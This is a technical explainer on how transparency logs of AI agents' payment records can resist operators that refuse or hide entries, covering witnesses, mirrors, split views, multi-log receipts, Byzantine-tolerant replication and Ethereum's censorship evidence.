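A witness is an independent party that co-signs an operator's tree heads after checking that each one extends the last. A witness could also forward submissions. PeerReview gives its own witnesses this job, and the wholesaler's log could copy the procedure:

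1. The wholesaler sends E5 directly to the operator and gets no receipt within ten minutes.
2. It signs E5 and sends it to several witnesses.
3. Each witness notes the time and forwards E5 to the operator.
4. If the operator does not answer, the witnesses publish that they suspect it. They withdraw the suspicion if it answers later.

The witnesses can now testify that the wholesaler submitted E5. If they forward it several times over different networks, it is also unlikely that every copy was lost. The operator can still deny receiving it, but it has to contradict several independent parties instead of one client with a stake in the outcome.

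Using witnesses only after a failure reduces overhead. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a signature exchange in which a third party likewise acts only if someone cheats or crashes. Sending every entry through the witnesses would give a more complete record, but a failed witness could then hold up honest submissions.

PeerReview's guarantee requires at least one honest computer among the suspect and its witnesses. If each of three witnesses independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are corrupt. Witnesses that the operator pays or chooses would not be independent. Witnesses would also see confidential payment records unless the wholesaler encrypted those records for the operator. If it did, the witnesses could not check whether E5 met the acceptance rules.

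The operator can avoid the charge of ignoring the message by replying with a rejection. It can also delay an entry by ignoring direct submissions and adding it only when a witness asks. The witness may be unable to force the operator to act. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes fair exchange and assumes a third party with enough leverage to force the others to complete the exchange. A witness to a log can only report what happened, so somebody else has to impose a penalty.

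A court could decide whether an entry was refused. Pagnia and colleagues use the term "weak fairness" for an arrangement in which an honest party can prove to an outside arbiter that it followed the protocol. They warn that lawsuits are expensive and that in most countries it was unclear what evidence a court would accept. A contract between the submitter and the operator could specify the evidence in advance, for example by stating that matching statements from two witnesses count as proof of delivery.

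### Signed refusals

The contract could also require the operator to sign every rejection. A useful refusal would include the hash of E5, the time, the version of the acceptance policy and the rule that the operator claims E5 broke. A regulator with a copy of E5 could then check it against that rule. If the operator rejected E5 for an invalid signature and the signature is valid, the operator has signed a false statement. RFC 9943 already requires this kind of check for accepted entries.

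An operator can avoid creating this evidence by not replying. The wholesaler would then need proof of delivery to show that the operator owed it a signed refusal, which is the original problem again. Signed refusals therefore work best together with witnesses. If honest operators always answer with a receipt or a signed refusal, repeated silence towards several witnesses becomes much more suspicious.

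The value of a signed refusal also depends on the reason the operator gives. A regulator can check "invalid signature" from E5 alone. It would need a reliable count of the wholesaler's earlier submissions to check "rate limit exceeded", and access to the operator's systems to check "temporarily overloaded". The contract could limit how often the operator may use such reasons, though that would be hard on an operator under a genuine attack.

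If the wholesaler never wanted E5 on record, it can delete a refusal as easily as a receipt. Requiring the operator to publish refusals in the log would stop the wholesaler from removing them, but anyone could then fill the log with junk by submitting invalid entries, which acceptance rules are supposed to prevent. A daily count of refusals for each client and reason would take less space, but the operator could leave refusals out of the count.

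### Test submissions

An outside tester can submit entries and see which ones the operator accepts, without relying on a client's report of what was sent. But operators can recognise Google's test entries by the authority that issued them, and Korzhitskii and Carlsson report that Apple's tests also use a special root.

Tests that look like ordinary entries are harder to arrange. For certificates, a tester could register ordinary domain names and get certificates for them from a normal certificate authority. For agents' payments, the tester could ask cooperating companies to mix test records with their real ones, or run a small company whose agent makes real payments. The tester would eventually have to reveal the tests so that nobody mistook them for real business, and would then need new ones.

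Random testing is a poor way to find rare refusals. If the operator refuses five of 10,000 submissions at random, 1,000 tests have a 39% chance of including at least one refusal. But about ten of those tests would fail for ordinary reasons, so one more failure would be weak evidence that the operator refused an entry.

The tester could do better by imitating the entries an operator has most reason to hide, such as payments to an account already linked to fraud. It could send each imitation at nearly the same time as a harmless record. If the harmless records went through but the imitations kept failing, an outage would not explain the difference. The test could therefore expose an operator that refuses entries because of their content.

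However, an operator protecting a particular client doesn't have to rely on an entry's contents to decide whether to refuse it. The client, in this case the wholesaler, can phone the operator and ask it to refuse E5. The operator then accepts every test entry, however realistic, and refuses only E5.

Another approach is to hide the contents of all entries until the operator has accepted them. RFC 9943 allows a submitter to sign a hash of a record instead of the record. An operator that sees only the hash of E5 cannot tell that the entry is embarrassing, although it still sees who submitted it and could refuse everything from that company. But the log then holds only a hash, so readers depend on the wholesaler to provide the record later. Hiding the contents would protect an honest wholesaler from an operator that refuses entries because of what they contain, but it would not stop the two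 from agreeing to leave E5 out.

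## What if an entry is in the log but some readers never see it?

An operator that accepts E5 can still hide it from the readers most likely to object. Suppose the wholesaler's agent meant to pay a supplier but used a fraudster's account number. The insurer holds the receipt for E5 and will check that the entry is in the log. The supplier's monitor would detect the wrong account immediately. To protect the wholesaler, the operator has to show E5 to the insurer while hiding it from the supplier.

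### Two trees that share a past

The operator can do this with a split view. Both readers have saved the tree head for four entries, with root R4. From there the operator keeps two lists:

| | Shown to the insurer | Shown to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth entry | E5 | E6 |
| Root for five entries | A5 = H(0x01 \|\| R4 \|\| L5) | B5 = H(0x01 \|\| R4 \|\| L6) |
| Sixth entry | E6 | E7 |
| Root for six entries | A6 = H(0x01 \|\| R4 \|\| H(0x01 \|\| L5 \|\| L6)) | B6 = H(0x01 \|\| R4 \|\| H(0x01 \|\| L6 \|\| L7)) |

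Each reader then runs its usual checks:

1. The insurer asks for proof that E5 is in the log. The operator sends the hash R4 and a signed tree head with root A5. The insurer computes L5 from its own copy of E5, joins R4 with L5 and gets A5.
2. The insurer asks for proof that the five-entry log extends the four-entry one. The operator sends L5, which again gives A5 when joined with R4.
3. The supplier's monitor asks for the same kind of proof. The operator sends L6 and a tree head with root B5, and the hashes match.
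4. The monitor downloads all five entries on its list and computes the root. It gets B5 and finds no payment to a wrong account.

These checks compare what the operator shows a reader now with what it showed the same reader earlier. As Treitz points out, they don't compare one reader's view with another's.

The operator can't merge the two lists later. To prove that B6 extends A5, it would have to supply a hash for the fifth entry that produces both roots, but A5 requires L5 there and B6 requires L6. The operator therefore has to maintain both trees for as long as the log runs and never send a reader the wrong one. It can partly tell readers apart by their behaviour, because a monitor downloads every entry while someone with a receipt asks for a single proof. Treitz suggests that monitors request inclusion proofs too, which would make them harder to single out.

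A harder-to-detect version of the attack uses only one list. The operator shows the insurer the tree with E5 and keeps showing the supplier the old four-entry tree. Sigsum (2021), a set of design notes from a project that logs software signatures, describes a monitor that is stuck or slowed down in this way. Nobody can prove misbehaviour afterwards, because the shorter tree is a genuine earlier version of the longer one. In Certificate Transparency, the rule against serving old tree heads limits how long the operator can keep showing the shorter tree.

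### Comparing tree heads

If the insurer sends its tree head for A5 to the supplier, and the supplier has the one for B5, they can show that the operator signed two different roots for a log of five entries. If the supplier has only the tree head for B6, it can still build the proof from its own copy of the list. The hashes L6, L7 and R4 produce the signed root B6 and show that the first five entries of that tree have root B5. A regulator can then see that B5 differs from A5 without the operator's help.

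The hard part of gossip like this is connecting the right readers. The insurer and the supplier both deal with the wholesaler but may not know of each other. Browsers have no standard way to communicate with each other, and Treitz notes that many are behind home routers or firewalls. One proposal was to relay the messages through websites, using a web header that is now deprecated.

In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, Hof and Carle (2017) designed a log for updates to Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and ran into a different problem. A newly installed computer would need a list of trustworthy monitors to compare tree heads with. Debian would probably have to run those monitors itself to be sure they were reliable, although their purpose is to hold Debian to account.

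Their alternative is for one log to record another's tree heads. The wholesaler's operator would submit each new tree head as an ordinary entry to a second log, run by a different company. The insurer would accept A5 only with proof that it was in the second log. A monitor would find all of the first log's tree heads in the second log and check each one against a root recomputed from the monitor's own copy of the entries. If the operator had submitted both A5 and B5, one of them would not match the recomputed root.

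The insurer can confirm that the second log contains A5, but somebody else has to read the rest of that log to find out whether it also contains B5. The second log's operator can't frame the first, because it can't forge the first operator's signature. But if the two operators collude, they can show split views of both logs, and the scheme offers no protection.

Readers who skip the check still benefit from those who make it, as long as the operators don't collude. The first operator can't tell who is consulting the second log, so it risks exposure whenever it shows someone a false view. The extra traffic is small. When Hof and Carle replayed two years of Debian updates (3,010 releases), an inclusion check used about 4 kilobytes. IETF's *CLL* (2026), a draft for logs that a company keeps locally, includes a similar step as an option, in which the company registers its tree heads with an outside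 transparency service.

### What a witness checks

With witnesses, the comparison happens before a reader accepts the tree head. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a shared specification that several kinds of log can use, works like this:

1. The operator sends the witness a new signed tree head, the size of the last tree head that the witness co-signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
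2. The witness checks the operator's signature, compares the old size with its own record and verifies the proof. If the log has not grown, the root has to be the same as before.
3. The witness saves the new tree head and returns its own signature with the time.

A witness that has co-signed A5 will reject B5, which has the same size but a different root. It will also reject B6, because the operator can't produce a valid consistency proof. The witness may keep the rejected request as evidence, since it carries the operator's signature.

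All of this depends on the witness keeping its record of each log's latest tree head. If it handles two requests at once and saves their tree heads in the wrong order, that record can revert to an older one, so the protocol requires it to check and save in a single step. Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, the manual for a system that co-signs records of AI agents' actions, warns that its standard witness loses its record of every log when it restarts. An operator could get the same honest witness to sign A5 before a restart and B5 after it.

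The time in the signature can limit how long a stale view goes undetected. According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness that co-signs a tree head states that, as of that time, this is the largest consistent tree head the witness has seen from that log. The supplier's monitor could require cosignatures less than an hour old. A witness that has signed the five-entry tree will not sign the four-entry tree again, so the operator could use an old cosignature to hide E5 for an hour at most. To hide it for longer, the operator would have to keep some witnesses from seeing the larger tree.

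### How many witnesses have to be dishonest?

A reader normally has a list of n witnesses and accepts a tree head if at least k of them have co-signed it. To create a split view, the operator needs k signatures on A5 for the insurer and another k on B5 for the supplier, or 2k in total. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them have to sign both. An honest witness will sign only one, so those who sign both must be dishonest or have lost their records.

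| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Unavailable witnesses that would block new tree heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a rule of two out of four, the operator can show A5 to one honest pair and B5 to the other. One dishonest witness is enough to defeat a rule of either two out of three or three out of five, if the operator can divide the honest witnesses evenly. Stricter rules provide much better protection but make the log more fragile.

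Real systems use small numbers of witnesses. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) gives three out of five as an example threshold and shows a built-in test policy that requires two out of three. Slides published by KTH, a Swedish university, assume that an attacker may control the log, the signer's key and a few of the Sigsum witnesses. Under the test policy, an attacker who controls the log and one witness can get two conflicting trees accepted if they can show each of the other two witnesses a different tree.

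The formula also assumes that both readers apply the same rule. If the insurer requires k cosignatures and the supplier's monitor requires m, the operator needs k + m − n dishonest witnesses. If the insurer accepts three of five signatures, a monitor that demands all five raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed from one to three. The witness protocol's unfinished section on monitors says that they may need more cosignatures than other readers for this reason. Monitors would then have to wait longer to collect the extra signatures. *mhutchinson's Checkpoint Distributor*, a service that distributes co-signed tree heads, offers files sorted by number of signatures and says that those with fewer are fresher.

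A monitor that ignores cosignatures gets no protection from them, because the operator can have every honest witness sign A5 and give the monitor B5. Debian's *sigsum-monitor* (2025), the manual page for Sigsum's monitoring tool, warned that the tool did not verify cosignatures. The tool also kept no record between runs, so after a restart it could not tell whether a new tree head extended the one it had seen before.

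Having many witnesses also helps little if the same people control several of them. Sigsum's first policy for real use lists three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges that the three companies' shared parent is a weakness. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses that custodians run in different places. But one Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and the article counts it as a single "reputational unit". For Sigstore's software-signing logs, the contributor haydentherapper has proposed letting readers group related witnesses and set one rule within each group and another across groups, so that the 15 devices, for example, could count as one vote.

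Many public witnesses are still trial services. In April 2026, Google offered witnesses for development and staging and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks, a Swiss network operator, was at a similar stage. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says the witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that nobody is paged when it goes down.

Adoption is uneven among the logs too. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the new version of its log adds entries in batches, which makes witnessing possible. But Sigstore kept version 1 as the default for its public service, partly because version 2 requires changes to users' software. Valsorda lists stronger protection against split views as one of the main differences between newer logs and Certificate Transparency. Cosignatures on tree heads would not directly protect today's browsers, which check only receipts.

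### Entries that nobody can download

Even if every reader and witness has the same tree, with E5 in fifth place, the operator can still withhold the record itself from the supplier. The insurer may see no problem, because its inclusion proof is valid.

Witnesses do not detect when an entry is hidden from some readers, because they never download entries. A tree head with 20 cosignatures can therefore cover an entry that only the operator has seen. Witnesses receive a tree head and at most 63 hashes per proof, and they need to keep only the latest tree head for each log. Transparency.dev gives the example of a log for device firmware, where a witness could not tell whether the logged firmware was legitimate or whether anyone could obtain it.

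A mirror is a cosigner that also keeps a copy of the log. *Transparency Log Mirrors* sets out the procedure:

1. The mirror receives a new tree head and checks it as a witness would, but does not sign it as a mirror yet.
2. The operator, or anyone else with the data, uploads the new entries in packages of up to 256. Each package comes with a proof, so the mirror can check it against the tree head.
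3. Once the mirror has stored all the entries, it signs the tree head and serves the entries to the public.

If the insurer accepts A5 only with signatures from two mirrors, the operator has to give the mirrors E5 first. The supplier can then get E5 from either mirror. E5 stays hidden only if each mirror is dishonest or loses the data. A dishonest mirror can sign without storing anything.

Mirrors also make it harder to hide an entry with a split view. A contributor to the discussion *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* explains that each mirror stays with one version of the log and serves that version's entries. Readers reject any version that lacks enough mirrors. If two versions both have enough, monitors that check all the mirrors can read both. An operator could divide honest mirrors between the versions, as it could honest witnesses, but E5 would still be public on some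 of them.

This protection requires far more storage than witnessing, since a mirror of a busy certificate log has to hold terabytes of entries. For the wholesaler, confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle, because a public mirror would reveal all its payments. The wholesaler could encrypt the records and give keys to its insurer and suppliers. The mirror would then ensure that they could download the encrypted E5, but it could not check that their keys would decrypt it.

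Chrome's developers plan to use mirrors for the proposed Merkle Tree Certificates format. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) has each certificate authority keep a log of everything it issues, so the authority both submits the entries and operates the log. Outside cosigners check the log, and some of them may mirror it. In its trial of the format, Chrome requires mirror signatures on certificates that must work on their own, and asks every participating authority to run a mirror that the others can use.

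In 2025, Chrome had not yet decided how many mirrors to require. Its options included signatures from two outside mirrors, from one outside mirror if the authority also published its own log, or from Chrome alone. The last option would make certificates smallest, but users would depend on Google to keep the entries available. Google (2026) has since proposed that organisations wanting to become authorities under the new system first prove themselves by running mirrors and monitors.

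### When a log shuts down

Certificate logs are temporary. Operators usually divide them by certificate expiry date and close each part when it is no longer needed, though faults close some early. IPng Networks, for example, retired one of its logs because of a bug in TesseraCT. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, Sigstore similarly starts a new signature log each year and archives the old one, and it planned to turn off its 2025 log after launching the next.

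An insurer that has saved E5, its inclusion proof and the co-signed tree head can still prove, long after the servers are gone, that E5 was in the log. But proving that the operator dropped E5 requires a full copy of the list, and after the shutdown someone else must have kept one. The rules for mirrors can require them to keep entries longer than the original log does or allow them to delete entries sooner, but mirrors may not delete anything without an agreed retention policy.

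Monitors can also miss entries added to a log after it closes. Suppose the wholesaler's log closes with 40,000 entries and the supplier's monitor stops reading it. The operator, or a thief with its key, then adds a 40,001st entry and signs a new tree head. A bank that still trusts the log's old key would accept the proof that the entry is in the log, but no monitor would see the entry. Haydentherapper's proposal would give readers the final tree head of each closed log, so they could reject anything added later.

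### Search services that miss entries

Most website owners do not read the logs. They rely on a monitoring company to tell them which certificates exist for their domain names. The company downloads the logs, extracts the names from each certificate, builds an index and searches it. It can lose an entry at any of these steps, even if every log operator is honest and every mirror has a full copy. The company normally does not provide proof that its answer is complete.

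*Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li et al., 2019) was the first systematic study of this problem. Li and colleagues collected the data from 88 public logs and queried five monitoring services about 6,000 websites chosen from a list of the million most popular, comparing about three million certificates. None of the five services could be relied on to return every certificate for a domain, and for some domains even their combined results were probably incomplete. A properly run log could therefore contain a fraudulent certificate that the website's owner never sees.

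Li and colleagues also judged it impractical for ordinary website owners to monitor the logs themselves. At the time, even the smallest set of logs that a monitor had to follow produced an average of five million records a day, or about 28 gigabytes.

For *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun and colleagues built a "watcher" that sends the same queries to several monitoring services and compares their answers. In a 52-day trial with six services and about 6,000 domains, it found 14 potential flaws in how the services were designed or built. So the problem had not gone away five years after the first study, although the number of flaws does not show whether the services were missing more or fewer certificates than before.

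The watcher's method misses an unusual certificate if all six services fail to read it, because their answers still agree. Finding it takes a separate copy of the logs and software that reads the certificate correctly. A monitoring company could publish its index as a key-ordered tree to prove that it had returned everything filed under a name, but the proof wouldn't reveal a certificate that the company had filed under the wrong name or left out of the index.

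The supplier in the example has an easier task than a website owner. If each payment record is one kilobyte, a million of them fill one gigabyte, which an ordinary laptop can download and search. The supplier still needs to search for more than its exact name, because an agent that gets an account number wrong may also misspell the payee's name.

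## Can an operator be made to accept an entry?

No protocol can force an operator to accept an entry it wants to refuse. But a system's designers can give the submitter other routes, so that one operator's refusal does not keep the entry off the record. The simplest is to have several independent logs and let the submitter choose among them.

### Receipts from k of N logs

Suppose seven companies run separate logs of agents' payments, and the insurer covers any payment that has receipts from two of them. If one operator refuses E5, the wholesaler can try the other six. It will fail to get two receipts only if at least six of the seven refuse.

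Write N for the number of operators and k for the number whose receipts the insurer demands. The wholesaler fails only if fewer than k operators are willing, so it takes N − k + 1 refusals to block an entry. Hiding an entry takes only k colluding operators, who issue the required receipts and then drop it. The other logs never receive it. With N = 7:

| Receipts required (k) | Operators who must refuse to block an entry | Operators who must collude to hide one |
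|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |

The two numbers in each row add up to eight, or N + 1. Requiring one more receipt (raising k by one) means one more operator must collude to hide an entry, but an honest submitter also needs one more operator's consent, so blocking takes one fewer operator. Only adding operators can make both harder. With nine operators and k = 4, blocking takes six and hiding takes four.

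Outages also count as refusals. If each of the seven logs is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, a wholesaler that needs all seven receipts will fail to get them 6.8% of the time. If it needs six, it will fail 0.2% of the time, and if it needs two, it will almost never fail.

Browsers have chosen a low k, requiring receipts from two of the seven or eight operators they recognise. A certificate valid for more than 180 days needs three receipts, but Treitz notes that two may come from the same operator, so two colluding operators can still hide it. The low k makes it very hard to block a certificate authority, but detecting collusion then depends on Chrome's audits.

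An honest wholesaler can make E5 harder to hide than the table suggests by sending it to all seven logs, even though the insurer asks for only two receipts. To hide E5, every operator that accepted it would then have to drop it. A wholesaler that wants E5 hidden will send it only to two operators willing to drop it.

The calculation also assumes that the operators decide independently. If six of the seven are in one country, a single court order could block E5. More logs also mean more work for the supplier's monitor, which has to read all seven because a given payment could be in any two of them.

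### One log run by several companies

The companies could instead run one log together. *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Wanner, Chuat and Perrig, 2020) presents a protocol for this called Logres. In a Byzantine fault, a computer may do anything, including send false messages and collude with other computers.

Logres works as long as more than half the servers are honest and functioning. If n is the number of servers and f the number that may misbehave, the condition is n > 2f. Five servers can therefore tolerate two bad ones. Suppose five companies run the servers A to E, and A and B want to keep E5 out:

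1. The wholesaler sends E5 to three servers, A, B and C. Since at most two can be bad, at least one of any three is honest. Here it is C.
2. Each server signs a list of the new entries it has collected and sends it to the others. A and B leave E5 off their lists, but C includes it.
3. The servers forward each other's lists, adding their own signatures, for f + 1 = 3 rounds in total. If a server has signed two different lists, the honest servers now have proof and treat its list as empty.
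4. Each honest server merges the five lists and adds the result to the log. E5 is in it because it was on C's list.
5. The servers exchange signatures on the new log. Readers accept it once it has f + 1 = 3 signatures.

The servers never vote on E5, so one honest server is enough to get it included. They also do not need a leader to sequence the entries, because they follow a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

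The forwarding rounds stop a bad server from showing different lists to different servers. In round three, an honest server accepts a new list only if it has three signatures. At least one must come from an honest server, which will already have sent the list to everyone else, so a bad server cannot give a second list to just one honest server at the last moment.

Three dishonest servers out of the five have enough signatures to publish a log without E5. They could also issue a false log that includes E5 and show it only to the insurer. Blocking and hiding therefore each take three dishonest servers, the same as with five separate logs and k = 3. The joint log is better because readers have only one list to read, and because the honest servers see each other's entries and can tell when E5 has disappeared.

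Wanner and colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated network with records the size of certificate log entries. With one new log a minute and up to 25 servers, it could handle the load of Google's Argon 2019 log, about 93,000 certificates an hour. That test allowed for only two bad servers, although the formula permits 12 out of 25. In another test, with ten servers, simulated attacks did not significantly change throughput.

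With five servers and 20 milliseconds for a message to travel between them, the shortest measured time between a request and its appearance in a new log was 44 milliseconds with no tolerated faults, 66 with one and 88 with two. Each extra tolerated fault adds a round. All the servers ran on a single machine, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly five companies' computers would do this on the open internet.

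A computer-checked proof covers the protocol, though not the prototype's code. Writing that proof revealed two flaws that the pen-and-paper proof had missed. Either flaw would have let an attacker stop the servers from producing a valid log and so keep out everyone's entries.

The proof assumes that messages between honest servers arrive on time. If an attacker cuts C's connection, C counts as faulty, so there are three faulty servers, including A and B.

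### Sanctioned payments on Ethereum

Most evidence on deliberate exclusion comes from Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a list of transactions that many computers keep jointly and add to in batches called blocks. Ethereum users normally broadcast a transaction to the whole network before anyone puts it in a block, so researchers can record when it appeared and how long it waited. Outsiders can't make comparable measurements when a submitter sends an entry privately to a log's operator.

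About every 12 seconds, Ethereum's protocol picks one participant, the proposer, to add the next block. Most proposers take a ready-made block from a specialist company called a builder, through an intermediary called a relay. Any of the three can try to leave a transaction out, but another proposer gets a turn about 12 seconds later.

In August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide who paid whom. Some relays then promised to filter out transactions involving sanctioned addresses.

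*Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2024) found that companies complying with the sanctions made 46% of Ethereum's blocks. After Ethereum changed how it chooses and builds blocks, the affected transactions waited 85% longer on average. The same figure follows if each block has a 46% chance of excluding a transaction, because the transaction then waits an average of 1 / (1 − 0.46) = 1.85 blocks instead of one.

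*SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions, about 68% longer than the 8.87 seconds for others. Both studies found delay, not permanent exclusion. Even a short delay can cost money, because it gives other traders more time to see a pending purchase, buy first and sell at the higher price.

The formula also shows why a few willing proposers make such a difference:

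| Share of blocks that exclude the transaction | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 block, or 12 seconds |
| 46% | 1.85 blocks, or 22 seconds |
| 80% | 5 blocks, or 1 minute |
| 99% | 100 blocks, or 20 minutes |
| 100% | Forever |

The 80% row is realistic. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) reports that two builders assembled more than 80% of all blocks in 2024 and 2025. If both refused a transaction and everyone else accepted it, it would still get into a block after about a minute. The wholesaler's log has a single operator, so it is in the last row.

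Filtering was also incomplete. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay let some sanctioned transactions through, although relays that had promised to block them let through far fewer. One reason was slow updating. Flashbots, a large relay, complied until OFAC added new Tornado Cash addresses in November 2022, then let transactions with those addresses through.

The sanctions had a larger effect on users. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked Tornado Cash on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025 and found that activity fell earliest and most sharply on Ethereum. The code still worked and transactions still got through, but many people stopped sending them. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

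### Going around a single operator

A rollup is closer to the wholesaler's log. It handles transactions outside Ethereum to make them cheaper, then records the results on Ethereum. Usually one company runs the sequencer, the computer that decides which transactions to accept and in what order. That company can refuse a transaction as easily as a log operator can refuse E5.

Many rollups therefore have forced inclusion. A user whom the sequencer ignores can send the transaction to Ethereum, and the rollup's rules then require it to be processed. *A Practical Rollup Escape Hatch Design* (2025) reports how L2Beat, a website that tracks rollups, classified these arrangements in December 2024:

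| What an ignored user can do | Share of rollups |
|---|---|
| Get a transaction included through Ethereum without the sequencer's help | About 73% |
| Force a withdrawal through Ethereum | 10.4% |
| Join a queue on Ethereum that the sequencer cannot selectively skip | 4.2% |
| Nothing | 12.5% |

The 73% is what remains after subtracting the other three categories. A forced withdrawal lets users take their money out, but not continue transacting as normal. The queue protects them from a sequencer that selectively censors them, but not from one that stops working.

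Some rollups also have a plan in case the proposer, the party that reports results to Ethereum, disappears. In about 21% of them, anyone may take over after a period of inactivity, commonly five to seven days. This does not help a user if the operator is active but refuses their transaction. A week would also be far too long to wait when a payment has been misdirected.

People do send transactions to rollups through Ethereum. *Rolling in the Shadows* (2024) counted 1,916,524 such transactions on three rollups, 76% of them on Arbitrum. But the count comes from bridges, the software people use to move assets between blockchains, so it includes ordinary transfers and does not show how many users were getting around a sequencer that had refused them.

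The wholesaler's log could copy forced inclusion by using a second company's public log as a noticeboard:

1. The operator refuses E5, so the wholesaler posts it on the noticeboard at 09:00.
2. Under the log's rules, the operator has to add anything on the noticeboard within 24 hours.
3. If E5 is still missing after the deadline, the insurer stops accepting the operator's new tree heads.

The wholesaler normally cannot prove a refusal, because it cannot show that it sent E5. Here the noticeboard provides that evidence, so if the log operator keeps refusing, anyone can check that it missed the deadline. However, the wholesaler now depends on the noticeboard's operator to accept E5. Rollups rely on Ethereum to accept such entries because so many proposers take turns proposing its blocks.

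### Inclusion lists

Ethereum's developers have proposed a way to make even a single block's builder accept transactions it would rather leave out. Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, in *EIP-7805*, call it FOCIL, short for fork-choice enforced inclusion lists. It relies on validators, the participants who propose blocks and vote on them:

1. For each 12-second slot, the protocol selects a committee of validators. The *focil-devnet-0 spec*, which describes a test network, sets its size at 16.
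2. Each member lists pending transactions that it has seen and broadcasts the list.
3. The next proposer, or its builder, collects the lists and puts their transactions in the block.
4. The validators who vote on the block have stored the lists too. They vote for the block only if it satisfies them.

A transaction needs to be on only one member's list. Suppose 90% of validators would leave it out. Without the lists, it has a 10% chance of getting into each block and waits ten blocks on average. With a committee of 16, the chance that every member leaves it out is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so the average wait is 1.2 blocks. This calculation assumes that validators still vote according to the rules when a list contains a transaction they dislike. If most of them refused, the lists would not help.

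Voting validators can reject the whole block, whereas a log's witnesses can only report that an operator ignored E5.

Full blocks are an exception, and *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) points out that a builder can therefore fill a block with its own transactions and leave out the listed ones. The builder could rarely do this for long, because Ethereum's fees rise exponentially when blocks stay full. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* proposes a different mechanism, FairFIL, under which a builder that keeps excluding transactions loses its entire reward for the block. The paper estimates that this would make sustained exclusion about ten times as expensive as under earlier proposals.

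FOCIL is not in use on Ethereum, and developers have postponed it twice. Its supporters promised in *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* that any valid transaction would be included "within a bounded timeframe". According to the Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026), developers had already moved FOCIL out of one upgrade, Glamsterdam, to reduce work. They then considered it for the next, Hegotá, and planned a first test network for 31 August 2026.

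In November, a group called Ethlabs proposed reconsidering FOCIL so that developers could concentrate on protecting Ethereum from quantum computers and AI (Basis Desk, *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027*, 2026). On 3 December, developers agreed to drop FOCIL from the Hegotá fork. According to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report by the news site Unchained, FOCIL's own champions led the withdrawal. All six teams that write the software for executing transactions agreed, citing FOCIL's complexity and lack of readiness. The decision still needed formal approval the following week.

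### The case for letting operators refuse

Anything that forces operators to accept wanted entries can also force them to accept unwanted ones, most obviously spam. In Logres, one bad server can put any amount of junk on its list, and the honest servers will merge it into the log. Wanner and colleagues leave the defence to whoever builds on the protocol, and suggest rate limits, identity checks and deduplication.

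A log could charge a fee for each record, as blockchains do for each transaction. At one cent per record, an honest company with 10,000 records a day would pay $100 a day, while an attacker sending ten million records would pay $100,000. But a fee would not deter someone who wants to insert a single harmful record.

Suppose a dismissed employee of the wholesaler still has access to the agent's signing key and submits a payment record whose description field contains a customer's medical history or a false accusation of fraud against a supplier. The operator has good reason to refuse the record. If the rules require the operator to accept it, it goes into a list designed so that nobody can remove anything undetected. With seven logs or five servers, there are also more copies, and more companies could be sued.

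An operator may also be legally bound to refuse an entry. The relays that filtered Tornado Cash transactions were trying to comply with sanctions, and a builder in the United States that ignored the sanctions would have been taking a legal risk. A company that might end up in court over other people's entries could reasonably decide not to run a log. Since k-of-N schemes and joint logs need many independent operators, a strict duty to accept every entry could undermine them.

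Some of this discretion can be written down in advance. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) describes a forced-inclusion queue with a blacklist. A new ban joins the same queue as the transactions and takes effect only when it reaches the front. For example, if E5 joins at 09:00 and the operator adds a ban on its payee at 09:05, E5 still goes through, but a payment to the same payee that joins at 09:10 does not. The operator can therefore refuse future entries under a public rule but cannot use a new rule to block one already waiting.

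However, rules written in advance will not cover everything. An operator that discovers a new kind of attack or a leaked signing key may need to stop accepting entries at once and explain later. The queue would make the operator process every entry already waiting, including the attacker's.

Sharing the decision also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. When one company runs the log, the wholesaler can sign a contract with it, and a regulator can fine it. With seven logs, each operator that refuses E5 can say the wholesaler had six others to choose from. In Logres, the honest servers can prove that a server signed two different lists, but not that A received E5 and ignored it. Ethereum divides the decision among builders, relays and proposers, and *Censorship Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* concludes that both neutrality and compliance with sanctions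 seem to suffer. Partial enforcement still lets sanctioned transactions through, while some lawful participants refuse them.

Delay is a smaller drawback in most of these designs. The wholesaler can ask all seven operators at once and stop when it has k receipts, so it waits only for the k-th fastest one. Logres needs more rounds to tolerate more bad servers. At the speed of the simulated network, 25 servers tolerating 12 faults would need 14 rounds, or about 0.3 seconds, if the amount of data stayed small. Real servers would need longer rounds, because an honest server whose messages arrive late counts as faulty.

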